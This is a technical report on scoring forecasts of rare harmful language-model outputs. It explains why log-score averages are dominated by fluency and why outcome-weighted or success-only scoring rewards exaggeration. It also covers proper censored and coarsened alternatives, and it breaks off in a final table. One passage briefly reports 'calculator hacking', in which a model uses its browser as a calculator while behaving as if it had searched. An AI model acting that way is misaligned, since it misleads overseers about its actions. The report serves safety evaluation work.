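# Proper scoring rules for rare harmful outputs of language models

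## What is being scored, and why rare harms vanish from an ordinary score

A proper scoring rule grades probability forecasts so that a forecaster does best, on average, by stating the probability it believes. The idea comes from weather forecasting. In *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) credit Brier (1950) with the first attempt at a score that forecasters could not improve by misreporting their beliefs, and McCarthy (1956) with the first clear statement of the general condition for such a score. Economists have since used these rules to find out what people believe, and machine-learning researchers use them to train models that output probabilities.

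A newer use of scoring rules is to grade forecasts of harmful outputs from language models. Before releasing a model, a developer would like to know how often it will write something harmful, and the outputs that matter most are often very rare. But the standard score for a forecast of text depends almost entirely on how well the forecaster predicts ordinary, harmless wording.

### The target model and the forecaster

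The target model is the language model under study. Given a prompt, it writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each at random from a distribution over its vocabulary, so the same prompt can give different outputs. Some outputs have a harmful property, such as giving working instructions for a poison. The harm rate is the probability that an output has that property, for a stated prompt or distribution of prompts.

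Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, study the harm rate of single prompts. They gave 313 harmful requests to several models trained to refuse them, and used another model, the judge, to label each answer as harmful or not. When Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, always took its most probable next token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When they drew 10,000 random answers to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. For many of these prompts, then, the harm rate is small but not zero. At a million queries a day, a harm rate of one in a million still produces one harmful output a day on average.

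The randomness can also come from the prompts. Wu and Hilton (2024) estimate how often a randomly drawn prompt leads to a given output in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, using small models that always choose the most likely token. The scoring problem is the same in both cases.

A forecaster is the person, statistical estimator or second model that produces the probabilities. It may predict only the harm rate, or it may predict a distribution over texts, which assigns a probability to every output the target model could write. Adding up the probabilities of all the harmful texts in that distribution gives a harm rate.

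### Grading a forecast and grading conduct

Grading a forecast is different from grading the target model's conduct, though the two are easy to confuse. The harm rate is a grade for conduct. Lower is better, and a developer may weight different harms in it as it sees fit. Propriety does not apply to this grade, because the target model is not reporting a belief when it writes a text and so cannot misreport one. A forecast does express a belief, so grading it requires a scoring rule, a function that assigns a penalty based on the stated probability and the outcome.

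Real forecasts show how much the grade for a model's conduct can differ from the grade for the forecast. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at OpenAI took old ChatGPT conversations, had GPT-5.4 write the next reply, and used the share of replies that a grader flagged as a forecast of the rate in live use. The team forecast 15.9 cases of violent wrongdoing per 100,000 turns, and the rate in live traffic was 15.9. For extremism, they forecast 1.3 and the rate was 4.6. The model's conduct was better on extremism, where the rate was lower, but the forecast was better on violent wrongdoing.

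The confusion is harder to avoid when the forecaster is itself a language model. Suppose the target model writes a poison recipe once in 10,000 outputs. A perfect forecaster must assign poison recipes a total probability of 1 in 10,000, so text sampled from it would contain them at that rate. Training the forecaster not to produce the recipes would make its output safer but its forecasts less accurate.

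### Two proper rules for a yes/no event

Let *p* be the true probability of an event, such as a harmful output, and *q* the probability that the forecaster states. If S(*q*, 1) is the penalty when the event happens and S(*q*, 0) the penalty when it does not, the expected penalty is

*p* S(*q*, 1) + (1 − *p*) S(*q*, 0).

The rule is proper if no forecast *q* has a lower expected penalty than the true probability *p*, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a higher one. A forecaster does not know *p*, but it can calculate the expected penalty using its own belief in place of *p*, and under a proper rule it minimizes that penalty by reporting its belief. Even a perfect forecaster incurs some penalty because outcomes are random, and statisticians call the expected penalty of forecasting *p* the entropy. Regret is the expected penalty of the actual forecast minus the entropy.

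The log score charges −ln *q* if the event happens and −ln(1 − *q*) if it does not. Its expected value is −*p* ln *q* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*), and the slope of this in *q* works out as

(*q* − *p*) / (*q*(1 − *q*)).

The slope is negative when *q* is below *p* and positive when *q* is above it, so the expected penalty has only one minimum, at the honest report *q* = *p*.

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome coded as 1 or 0. Its expected value is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which rearranges to

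(*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The forecast appears only in the squared term, the regret, which is zero at *q* = *p* and positive everywhere else. *Generating Probabilities From Numerical Weather Forecasts by Logistic Regression* (2009) uses the regret in the same way to show that the Brier score is strictly proper.

Plausible-looking rules can fail this test, and the failure does the most damage when events are rare. One such rule uses the absolute difference between forecast and outcome instead of the squared difference. Its expected value is *p* + *q*(1 − 2*p*), which is lowest at *q* = 0 for any *p* below one half. A forecaster who believes that the harm rate is 1 in 10,000 would therefore do best to report that harm never happens. Zero–one loss, which counts a forecast as right or wrong according to which side of one half it falls on, is a milder case. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*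 (2023) gives it as an example of a rule that is proper but not strictly proper. An honest report is never worse than another under this rule, but a forecast of 49% and a forecast of one in a million get the same penalty.

The log and Brier scores are both strictly proper, yet they differ a great deal in how much a mistake about a tiny probability costs. As an illustration, let the true harm rate be 1 in 10,000 and the forecast 1 in 1,000,000. The Brier regret is (0.0001 − 0.000001)², or about 0.0000000098, against an entropy of about 0.0001. Being wrong by a factor of a hundred raises the expected penalty by about a hundredth of one percent. The log regret is

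0.0001 × ln(0.0001 / 0.000001) + 0.9999 × ln(0.9999 / 0.999999) ≈ 0.00046 − 0.00010 = 0.00036,

against an entropy of about 0.00102, so the same mistake raises the expected penalty by some 35%. (The unit is the nat, the unit of information when logarithms are natural.) Wu and Hilton make the point against squared error with a more extreme case, an estimate of 10⁻¹⁰ for a true probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, which squared error barely registers.

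Adding, say, 100 points to the forecaster's penalty whenever an output turns out harmful does not make harm count for more when forecasters are compared. *Proper local scoring rules* (2011) states in general form that two scoring rules have the same regret if the difference between them depends only on the outcome. The extra points reflect the language model's behavior rather than the quality of the forecast. Every forecaster receives the same extra points on the same output, so their ranking does not change.

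### From one event to a whole text

The log score extends to text with almost no extra work. If Q is the forecaster's distribution over texts, the penalty for an output *x* is −ln Q(*x*). A language model gives the probability of a text as a product, the probability of each token given the tokens before it, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

−ln Q(*x*) = −ln Q(*x*₁) − ln Q(*x*₂ | *x*₁) − ln Q(*x*₃ | *x*₁, *x*₂) − …

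This is the ordinary training loss of language models. Perplexity, the usual published measure of how well a model predicts text, is the exponential of the average loss per token.

One practical reason the log score is used almost exclusively here is that it is local, meaning that the penalty depends only on the probability the forecaster gave to the text that occurred. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Shao, Meng and colleagues, 2024) notes that no other strictly proper rule is local. Computing the Brier score of a whole text would require the squared probability of every text that could have occurred, and there are about 10⁹⁴⁰ of those with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a length of 200. The paper instead applies the Brier score to each token separately, which keeps it strictly proper. However, this does not single out the tokens that bear on harm, because every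 token of every output still contributes to the score.

### The three parts of the regret

If P is the target model's true distribution over texts, the regret of the log score is the average of ln(P(*x*)/Q(*x*)) over texts drawn from P. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which *Predictive Inference Based on Markov Chain Monte Carlo Output* (2016) lists as the log score's divergence.

Now suppose that every text either has the harmful property or lacks it. (In practice a judge decides, and its mistakes matter a good deal when harm is rare.) The probability of a harmful text is the harm rate times the probability of that particular text among harmful ones. In symbols, P(*x*) = *p* · P(*x* | harmful), and likewise Q(*x*) = *q* · Q(*x* | harmful), where *q* is the harm rate that the forecaster's distribution implies. For a harmless text, 1 − *p* and 1 − *q* take the place of *p* and *q*.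 Putting these products into the logarithm separates the rates from the wording, and averaging over all texts gives

regret = R + *p* · D(harmful) + (1 − *p*) · D(harmless).

R is the log regret of the harm rate alone, which was 0.00036 above. D(harmful) is the forecaster's error about the wording of harmful outputs, measured by how far its predicted distribution over those outputs is from the true one. D(harmless) is the corresponding error for harmless outputs. The split is exact for any forecaster.

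The score gives errors about harmless wording nearly their full weight, but it multiplies errors about harmful wording by the harm rate *p*. The rate error R also shrinks with *p*. When *p* is small, underestimating it a hundredfold makes R about 3.6 times *p*, so the same mistake counts for less when harm is rarer.

Consider two forecasters of a target model that writes 200-token outputs and has a harm rate of 1 in 10,000. Forecaster A states the harm rate exactly. Forecaster B says 1 in 1,000,000, but predicts harmless text slightly better, by 0.01 nats per token. That is a very small edge: it means that B gives the tokens that occur a probability about one percent higher than A does, 0.505 where A says 0.500. Both describe harmful outputs equally well. (All of this is illustration, with round numbers.)

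We expect one harmful text in 10,000 outputs. On that text, the penalty is ln 1,000,000, or about 13.8 nats, under B's harm rate and ln 10,000, or about 9.2 nats, under A's, so B falls behind by 4.6. On each of the 9,999 harmless texts, B gains about 0.0001 nats on A because it gave harm a lower probability, for a total of about 1.0. B's error about harm therefore loses it a net 3.6 nats over the whole run, while it gains 0.01 × 200 × 9,999, or about 20,000 nats, from the wording of harmless text.

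Per output, B loses 0.00036 nats and gains 2, which is over 5,000 times as much. B therefore gets the better score even though it understates the harm rate by a factor of 100. A lead of 0.000002 nats per token would have been enough for B to score better.

Accurately predicting the wording of harmful outputs hardly improves the score either. For comparison, the table includes a third error, that of a forecaster whose predictions of harmful text are off by 0.25 nats per token. This is twenty-five times the difference between A and B on the wording of harmless outputs.

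| Error | Size in one output | Multiplied by | Contribution to the score (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm rate understated a hundredfold | – | – | 0.00036 |
| Harmful wording, 0.25 nats per token | 50 nats | 0.0001 | 0.005 |
| Harmless wording, 0.01 nats per token | 2 nats | 0.9999 | 2.0 |

The log score is still proper, because a forecaster that matched P exactly would have the lowest expected penalty. But all real forecasters are imperfect, and propriety doesn't determine how those rank against each other. Waghmare and Ziegel stress that different proper rules rank imperfect forecasters differently even on unlimited data, so the choice of rule has to depend on what the forecast is for. For text, the log score ranks forecasters mostly by how well they predict the wording of outputs, regardless of content.

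In an experiment, models with good average scores still fit rare text poorly. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, trained one model on 1.5 million web sentences and treated its output as the language to learn, so they knew the true probability of every sentence. They then trained other models on a million sentences from this artificial language, selected those with the best average log score on held-out text, and tested them on 500,000 new sentences. The selected models gave the new sentences too little probability, and the shortfall grew as the sentences got rarer.

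Some average shortfall was inevitable, because the mean of ln(P/Q) over sentences drawn from P is the regret, which cannot be negative. The more informative result is that the shortfall grows as sentences get rarer, but this carries over to harm only loosely. The models were of GPT-2's generation, and a rare sentence differs from a rare property. Any particular 200-token text is extremely improbable, whether or not it is harmful, while a harm rate sums the probabilities of an enormous number of texts.

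### Asking only for the rate

A simple way to keep fluency out of the score is to ask the forecaster only for rates of misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues did this with GPT-5.4. They forecast one rate for each of twenty categories and scored each rate with the log score, averaged over the sampled turns. Their worst miss was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns and found 35.2. If the observed rate is the true one, the regret is about 0.0007 nats per turn, or some 500 nats over the roughly 700,000 turns they sampled. Predicting wording well could not offset this loss, because the score does not include wording. A tiny penalty per output is not a problem as long as it isn't added to much larger terms.

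The problem also appears, in a milder form, between categories. Williams and colleagues forecast 36.5 cases of harassment per 100,000 turns and observed 63.4, so they were off by a factor of 1.7 and, by the same arithmetic, their regret was about 0.00008 nats. Their extremism forecast was off by a factor of 3.5, but its regret was about 0.000025 nats, less than a third as much, because extremism was rarer. They write that in practice they care about multiplicative errors, and they report those alongside the log score. Wu and Hilton chose a loss that depends only on the ratio of truth to estimate, for much the same reason. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) have since proposed one that also stays finite when the estimate is zero.

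A rate also doesn't show what the harmful outputs contain, which a developer may need to know to prevent them. Grading a forecast of that content requires a score on whole texts that gives more weight to the harmful ones. Simply multiplying each text's penalty by how relevant the text is to harm makes the score improper.

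## Why multiplying a score by relevance rewards exaggeration

Outcome weighting multiplies the forecaster's ordinary penalty by a weight w(*x*) that depends on the target model's output *x*. An evaluator who cares about poison recipes but not small talk could make w(*x*) large for harmful outputs and small for the rest, so that harmful outputs make up much of the total penalty. But the forecaster can then lower its expected penalty by overstating how common harmful outputs are.

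Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Comparing Density Forecasts Using Threshold- and Quantile-Weighted Scoring Rules*, warned that forecasters could hedge a recently developed test based on weighted likelihoods, meaning that they could improve their result by misreporting. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, set out the general result behind the warning. If P is the true distribution, the best report under outcome weighting is

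P′(*x*) = w(*x*) P(*x*) / W,

where W is the average weight, the sum of w(*x*) P(*x*) over all texts. In words, the forecaster should multiply each true probability by the weight and rescale so that the probabilities again add up to one.

The expected weighted penalty of a forecast Q is the sum of P(*x*) w(*x*) S(Q, *x*) over all texts. Since P(*x*) w(*x*) equals W P′(*x*), this sum is W times the ordinary expected penalty Q would receive if outputs came from P′ instead of P. The forecast doesn't affect W, and S is proper, so the forecaster minimizes the expected weighted penalty by reporting P′, under which harmful outputs are more common than under P. Brehmer and Gneiting (2018) note in *Properization* that the weighted score is improper unless the weight is the same for every outcome.

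### The best report on a yes/no event

Let the weight be *a* for a harmful output and 1 for a harmless one. Under the log score, the expected weighted penalty of stating *q* when the harm rate is *p* is

−*a* *p* ln *q* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*).

Its slope in *q* is −*a* *p*/*q* + (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*), which is zero when *a* *p*(1 − *q*) = (1 − *p*)*q*. Under the Brier score the expected weighted penalty is

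*a* *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*²,

with slope −2*a* *p*(1 − *q*) + 2(1 − *p*)*q*, and this is zero under the same condition. Both scores therefore have the same best report:

*q* = *a* *p* / (*a* *p* + 1 − *p*).

Put in terms of odds, the forecaster should multiply the true odds of harm by *a*.

Suppose the harm rate *p* is 1 in 10,000 and harmful outputs get a weight *a* of 10,000 to offset their rarity. Then *a* *p* = 1, and the best report is 1/1.9999, or about 0.5. An honest forecaster has an expected weighted log penalty of about 9.21, while one who reports 0.5 has a penalty of about 1.39. Any report between 1 in 10,000 and 9,999 in 10,000 has a lower expected penalty than the honest one. The gap is smaller with the weighted Brier score, but the honest forecaster's expected penalty is still about 1.0, compared with 0.5 for a report of 0.5.

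Restricting relevance weights to between 0 and 1 doesn't help, because only their ratio matters. A weight of 1 on harm and 0.0001 on everything else gives the same best report as weights of 10,000 and 1. Multiplying by relevance penalizes a low stated harm rate more heavily on harmful outputs without penalizing a high one more heavily on harmless outputs. Adding the same points to every forecaster's penalty doesn't have this effect.

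With whole texts, graded weights also distort the relative probabilities of different harmful outputs. Suppose that two kinds of harmful output are equally common, and the evaluator gives one a relevance weight of 1 and the other 0.5. The report with the best expected score then gives the first kind twice the probability of the second. A developer using the forecast to find out which harm occurs more often would see a difference that comes only from the evaluator's weights.

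A forecaster can exaggerate without intending to exploit the score. If a developer trains a second model to forecast harm and multiplies its loss on harmful examples by 10,000, training will push that model's stated probability toward 0.5 in the example above. Improper rules can also misrank forecasters who aren't trying to exploit them. Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026), in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, simulated 10,000 forecasts of when a product would fail. The linear score, an improper rule that uses no outcome weights, ranked a forecaster who used the wrong failure rate above one who had the same information and used the right rate. The log score ranked them correctly.

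An evaluator who knew that a forecaster had optimized against the weight could recover its belief by dividing the stated odds by 10,000, but the same correction would make an honest forecaster's report wrong. A better fix applies the weight to the forecast as well as the outcome, which can keep the score proper. *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores* (Allen, Ginsbourger and Ziegel, 2022) and the scoringrules software guide *Weighted scoring rules* both use "outcome-weighted" for one such proper score, whereas this report uses it only for the improper product.

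### Looking only at the disasters

The extreme case is a weight of 1 on harmful outputs and 0 on all others. The best report is then the true distribution among harmful outputs alone, which implies a harm rate of 100%.

Scoring only the cases where harm occurred has the same effect as the 0/1 weight, which few evaluators would choose on purpose. Suppose that 5 of 10,000 outputs are harmful. With the 0/1 weight, a forecaster's average penalty is its total penalty on those five divided by 10,000. An evaluator who discards the harmless outputs divides the same total by 5. The second average is 2,000 times the first for every forecaster, so both methods rank the forecasters in the same order.

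Lerch and colleagues call the resulting problem the forecaster's dilemma. If people judge forecasts only after a catastrophe, a forecaster who gave it a small probability can look negligent even if that probability was exactly right. As a result, "always predicting calamity becomes a worthwhile strategy", and forecasters must choose between reporting honestly and protecting their reputations. One of their examples is the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. Italy tried a group of seismologists for failing to warn the public, and in 2012 a court convicted six scientists and a government official of involuntary manslaughter. The country's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015.

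### The extremist forecaster

Lerch and colleagues show the effect in a simulation. In each of 10,000 rounds, they drew a signal from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/3, then an outcome from a normal distribution centered on the signal, with variance 2/3. The perfect forecaster sees the signal and states the true distribution of the outcome given that signal. The unconditional forecaster states the overall distribution of outcomes, which is the best it can do without seeing the signal. The extremist sees the signal but shifts the true distribution upward by 2.5.

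They scored all three on every round, then only on rounds with an outcome above 1.64, the top 5% of the distribution. They also applied proper weighted scores that emphasize the same region, including the censored likelihood score, which treats all outcomes below the threshold as a single outcome.

| Forecaster | Log score, all rounds | Log score, top 5% only | Censored likelihood score, all rounds |
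|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1.22 | 2.30 | 0.164 |
| Unconditional | 1.42 | 3.03 | 0.204 |
| Extremist | 5.90 | 1.88 | 2.205 |

On all rounds the extremist is far behind, and on the top 5% it wins. The proper weighted scores restore the right order. (Lerch and colleagues doubt that these scores are better than the ordinary log score at telling forecasters apart in a limited sample, while *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing* (2016) argues that they can be.)

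The extremist wins because high outcomes usually come from a moderate signal and a large random deviation. In rounds with an outcome of 2, the average signal is only 0.67, so on average the perfect forecast is centered 1.33 below the outcome and the extremist's forecast is centered 1.17 above it. The perfect forecaster made no mistake in those rounds, since the signal contained no information about the direction of the deviation.

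The same reversal occurs with real forecasts. Lerch and colleagues compared models of quarterly growth in US gross domestic product from 1985 to 2011. On current-quarter forecasts, a model with time-varying parameters had a better (lower) average log score than a simpler model with fixed parameters, 0.83 against 1.04. When they kept only the quarters with growth below 0.1, roughly a tenth of the data, the simpler model scored better, 1.63 against 2.02. For inflation, restricting the data to high values made all four models appear worse at forecasting the current quarter than at forecasting a year ahead, which is implausible.

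### Why sampled text is a bad case

The reversal depends on how predictable the outcomes are. When Lerch and colleagues made the signal explain most of the variation in outcomes, the perfect forecaster scored best even on the top 5%. The extremist scored better only when enough of the variation was random.

For the log score, we can calculate how much randomness the extremist needs to win. The two forecasts have the same spread, so the extremist does better when the average gap between outcome and signal, over the selected rounds, is more than 1.25, half of its 2.5 bias. That gap equals the random share of the variance times the average selected outcome. In the top 5%, the average outcome is about 2.06, so the random share must exceed 1.25/2.06, or about 61%. The simulation used 67%, just above this threshold. The threshold falls as the selected events get rarer. If the evaluator keeps only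 the top 1 in 10,000, the average selected outcome rises to about 3.96, and a random share of 32% is enough for this extremist to win.

Sampled text has a great deal of randomness, because the target model draws each token by chance. Even a forecaster that knew the model's distribution exactly could not tell which of 10,000 answers to the same prompt would be the harmful one. How much this matters depends on how the harm is spread over prompts. Consider two target models, each with an overall harm rate of about 1 in 10,000 (again an illustration):

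- The first answers one prompt in 10,000 harmfully 99% of the time and never answers the others harmfully. On the harmful outputs, a perfect forecaster that sees the prompt pays −ln 0.99, or 0.01.
- The second answers every prompt harmfully once in 10,000 draws. On the harmful outputs, the perfect forecaster pays −ln 0.0001, or 9.2.

An alarmist who states 90% for every prompt receives a penalty of 0.105 on the harmful outputs of either model. The alarmist therefore does worse than the perfect forecaster on the first model and much better on the second. The Llama model that Angell and colleagues sampled is more like the second, because its harmful answers were spread over most of the requests.

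However, predictability doesn't remove the incentive to exaggerate. An alarmist who stated 99.9% would receive a penalty of only 0.001 and win on the first model too. The simulation used one family of bell-shaped distributions and an extremist with a fixed bias, but for a yes/no event, scoring only the harmful cases always gives the best score to the highest stated probability, whatever the target model is like.

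### Weights that do no damage

A forecaster still does best by reporting honestly if the evaluator fixes the weights before the outcome. If a prompt has weight *v* whatever the target model answers, its expected penalty is *v* times the ordinary expected penalty, and the same report minimizes both. An evaluator may therefore count prompts about biology ten times as much as others, or leave out prompts about cooking. Similarly, if the forecaster states a separate rate for each category of harm, the evaluator may give each category's question a fixed severity weight, but may not multiply a score by the severity of the output that occurred.

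Such weights are meant to affect which imperfect forecaster scores best. Weights that depend on the output can reward exaggeration, but they are legitimate when they correct a known bias in the sampling, as likelihood-ratio weights do.

Lerch and colleagues explain that an evaluator can also safely check honesty by grouping cases by forecast. For example, the evaluator can collect all the prompts that a forecaster gave 1% and see whether about 1% of the outputs were harmful. A forecaster that makes the best use of its information passes this check at every stated probability. If the evaluator instead groups by outcome and looks at the harmful outputs, the same forecaster seems to fail badly, because it stated 1% for outputs that were all harmful.

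The check does not extend to ranking forecasters on a selected group. *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (2021) warns that the dilemma can arise whether an evaluator keeps only the cases in which an extreme event occurred or only those in which someone forecast one. For example, if an evaluator scores each forecaster only on prompts that forecaster rated above 1%, a forecaster can avoid a difficult prompt by stating 0.9%. The evaluator should score all forecasters on the same prompts and choose those prompts without using their forecasts.

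Grouping by the forecast can also mislead when the forecast is itself a small sample. Bröcker and Bouallègue (2020), in *Stratified rank histograms for ensemble forecast verification under serial dependence*, study weather forecasts that each consist of a set of simulated outcomes. Their reliability test stays valid when they group cases by information available at forecast time, but they cite earlier work showing that grouping by the simulated outcomes alone can make a reliable system look unreliable. A harm rate estimated by counting has a similar problem. If 10,000 prompts all have a harm rate of 1% and a forecaster samples 100 outputs from each, about 180 prompts will show four or more harmful outputs by chance. The forecaster will state a rate of at least 4% for those prompts, but only about 1% of their new outputs will be harmful.

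### A red-team set of successes

Red-teamers try to provoke a model into harmful outputs, and they naturally save only the attempts that worked. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 attempts succeed and a developer uses those 20 to compare two forecasters, one who gave every attempt a 2% chance of success and one who gave every attempt 90%. On the saved attempts, the 90% forecaster scores better, with an average log penalty of 0.105 against 3.91 for the accurate forecaster. On all 1,000 attempts, the accurate forecaster scores better, with 0.098 against 2.26.

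The saved set breaks the rule because whether an attempt is saved depends on its outcome. Scoring the 20 cases with a proper score can't fix this, since the developer has already applied the 0/1 weight by discarding the failures. The red team has to record the failures too, or at least a random sample of them and how many it discarded.

The saved prompts are still useful for new forecasts. If the developer runs each prompt again and scores forecasts of the new outputs, it has selected the prompts before the outcomes occur, so reporting honestly is again the best strategy. The same is true of prompts that succeeded against a different model. Forecasters should know how the developer chose the prompts, because a prompt that succeeded once is more likely than average to succeed again. The scores measure how well they forecast harm on prompts of that kind, which may differ considerably from how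 well they forecast it in ordinary use.

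## Weighted scores that stay proper for text

An evaluator can emphasize harmful outputs without rewarding exaggeration by applying the relevance weight to the forecast as well as to the outcome. Diks, Panchenko and van Dijk (2011) proposed two versions of the log score that do this, the conditional likelihood score and the censored likelihood score. They considered forecasts of numbers, but Holzmann and Klar define both scores for outcomes of any kind in *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing*, so the formulas also work for texts.

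Both scores use the average weight under the forecast,

W(Q) = the sum of w(*x*) Q(*x*) over all texts.

For now, let the weight w(*x*) be 1 for harmful texts and 0 for harmless ones. W(Q) is then *q*, the harm rate that the forecaster's distribution implies.

### The conditional score

The conditional likelihood score is

−w(*x*) ln(Q(*x*) / W(Q)).

The forecaster's penalty is zero for a harmless output and −ln(Q(*x*)/*q*) for a harmful output *x*. The ratio Q(*x*)/*q* is the probability the forecaster gives to *x* given that the output is harmful, so this penalty is the ordinary log score for the wording of harmful outputs.

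Under outcome weighting, the best report is the true distribution multiplied by the weight and rescaled. The conditional score multiplies and rescales every forecast before grading it, so a forecaster who reports the true distribution gets the lowest expected penalty. Holzmann and Klar prove that the same correction works for any proper rule.

Unfortunately, rescaling removes the harm rate from the score. Suppose one forecaster puts the harm rate at 1 in a billion and another puts it at 1 in 100, but they agree on how likely each text is among harmful outputs. Both expect a particular poison recipe to make up one in a thousand harmful outputs. The first gives that recipe a probability of 10⁻¹² and the second gives it 10⁻⁵, but after dividing by their own harm rates, both arrive at 0.001 and receive a penalty of 6.9 nats. Both also receive zero penalty on every harmless output. Holzmann and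 Klar call this remarkable, since the evaluator has to know the forecaster's harm rate to compute a score that doesn't depend on it.

The problem is worse when harm is rare. If the true harm rate is 1 in 10,000 and the evaluator draws 1,000 outputs, there is a 90% chance that none is harmful, and then every forecaster scores zero. The score is also undefined for a forecaster who gives harm a probability of zero. In *Weighted scoringRules*, a guide to a statistics package, Allen (2023) therefore recommends such scores only when every outcome has some weight or the events of interest are not rare.

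### The censored score

The censored likelihood score adds a penalty for irrelevant outcomes:

−w(*x*) ln Q(*x*) − (1 − w(*x*)) ln(1 − W(Q)).

With a 0/1 weight, the penalty is −ln Q(*x*) for a harmful output *x* and −ln(1 − *q*) for any harmless one. This is the ordinary log score on a shorter list of outcomes, in which each harmful text has its own entry and all the harmless texts share one. Statisticians call an observation censored when they know only that it fell outside some range. The ordinary log score is proper on any list of outcomes, so the censored score is too.

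The penalty on a harmful text splits into two parts, because Q(*x*) is the harm rate times the probability of the text among harmful ones:

−ln Q(*x*) = −ln *q* − ln(Q(*x*)/*q*).

The last term is the conditional score. The term −ln *q* is what the log score charges for the yes/no event "the output is harmful" when the event happens. On a harmless output the conditional score is zero and the yes/no score is −ln(1 − *q*), which is again the censored score. So for every output,

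censored score = conditional score + log score of the yes/no event.

The two forecasters above no longer tie. On the poison recipe, the one who said 1 in a billion gets a penalty of 27.6 nats and the one who said 1 in 100 gets 11.5. On each harmless output, the first gets almost no penalty and the second gets 0.01. If the true harm rate is 1 in 10,000, their regrets are about 0.0011 and 0.0095 nats per output. Understating the rate by a factor of 100,000 therefore produces less regret than overstating it by a factor of 100. This comes from the log score for the yes/no event, not from censoring.

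An evaluator who dislikes that behavior can use a different score. Holzmann and Klar show that adding any strictly proper rule for the yes/no event to the conditional score also gives a proper score. One such rule gives the penalized weighted likelihood score of Pelenis (2014), which for a 0/1 weight assigns −ln Q(*x*) − 1 + *q* to harmful outputs and *q* to harmless ones. Holzmann and Klar describe this score as lying between the conditional and censored scores, with less emphasis on the rate than the censored score. For rare harms it nearly matches the censored score, because −ln(1 − *q*) is almost equal to *q* when *q* is small. With a true rate of 1 in 10,000 and a forecast of 1 in 1,000,000, both scores give an average penalty of about 0.00036 nats for the error.

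### How much fluency still counts

Of the three parts of the plain log score's regret, censoring removes only the error about harmless wording. The rate error and the error about harmful wording remain:

R + *p* · D(harmful).

This reverses the result for forecasters A and B in the first section. B no longer gets credit for predicting harmless wording, so A, whose harm rate is exactly right, wins by 3.6 nats over 10,000 outputs.

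Fluency still matters within harmful outputs. A poison recipe consists mostly of ordinary words, so a forecaster who predicts ordinary words well will predict most of the recipe well. If harmful outputs are 200 tokens long, a lead of 0.018 nats per token on harmful text, which means giving each token a probability about 2% higher, adds up to 3.6 nats per harmful output. At a harm rate of 1 in 10,000, that averages 0.00036 nats per output, enough to cancel out the hundredfold error in the rate. A forecaster who understates the rate by a factor of two needs a lead of only about 0.001 nats per token to offset the error.

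These comparisons don't depend on how rare the harm is, since both errors shrink in proportion to *p*, but they do depend on the length of the harmful outputs. If those run to 2,000 tokens, the same advantage per token adds up to ten times as much, while the penalty for misstating the rate stays the same.

The evaluator can give the rate more weight without losing propriety. A hundred times a strictly proper rule is still strictly proper, so Holzmann and Klar's result allows the evaluator to add the conditional score to a hundred times the yes/no log score. The hundredfold error in the rate then worsens the score by 0.036 nats, while the advantage in wording still improves it by 0.0002 nats. No single multiplier is correct, because the choice depends on how much the evaluator cares about the content of harmful outputs compared with their frequency. A per-token advantage on harmful text is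 also a poor measure of whether a forecaster foresaw the content.

A language model used as a forecaster can compute Q(*x*) for any given text, but in practice nobody can add up its probabilities over all harmful texts to find its harm rate *q*. The forecaster has to output *q* separately, or the evaluator has to estimate it by sampling from the forecaster.

### Scoring labels instead of texts

Coarsening removes the remaining credit for fluency, so a forecaster can't gain by predicting an output's wording. The evaluator replaces each output with its harm category, or with "none", and scores only the forecaster's probabilities for these labels. If the forecaster supplied a distribution over texts, its probability for a label is the total probability of the texts with that label.

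The principle is to treat the forecast and the outcome alike. Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, apply it to medical studies that end before every patient has had the event being studied. If a patient is still well after five years, the researchers know only that the event will come later. They therefore grade a forecast of the event time on the probability it gives to "later than five years" and ignore how it spreads that probability over later years. The resulting score is strictly proper only for what the study can observe, so two forecasts that differ only after the fifth year get the same penalty.

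When the end of follow-up varies at random, Jonkers and colleagues average over the possible end dates, using a distribution fixed independently of the forecast. Some earlier methods computed their weights from the forecast under evaluation, and in the experiments these could rank a wrong forecast above the true one. For text, likewise, every forecaster must be scored on the same categories, and the rule that assigns outputs to categories must not depend on anyone's forecast.

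A coarsened score gives no credit for predicting which harmful content appears. Suppose two forecasters both expect poison recipes at the correct rate, but one expects recipes based on household chemicals and the other expects recipes based on plants. They get the same score even if every actual recipe uses household chemicals. A developer who wants to know what to filter would have good reason to prefer the first forecaster.

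Finer labels recover some of this. Say that 90% of the recipes use household chemicals and 10% use plants, and that one forecaster has the shares the wrong way round. If the evaluator splits the category in two, this forecaster's regret rises by

0.0001 × (0.9 ln 9 − 0.1 ln 9) ≈ 0.00018 nats,

or about half the cost of the hundredfold error in the rate. If the evaluator went on splitting until every harmful text had its own label, the result would be the censored score. So the number of categories determines how much the content of harmful outputs counts, and the evaluator can stop splitting before the labels start to pick up differences in wording.

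The table compares the scores on three errors, again with a harm rate of 1 in 10,000 and outputs of 200 tokens. The entries are regrets in nats per output.

| Score | Harm rate understated a hundredfold | Harmful wording, 0.01 nats per token | Harmless wording, 0.01 nats per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain log score | 0.00036 | 0.0002 | 2.0 |
| Conditional likelihood score | 0 | 0.0002 | 0 |
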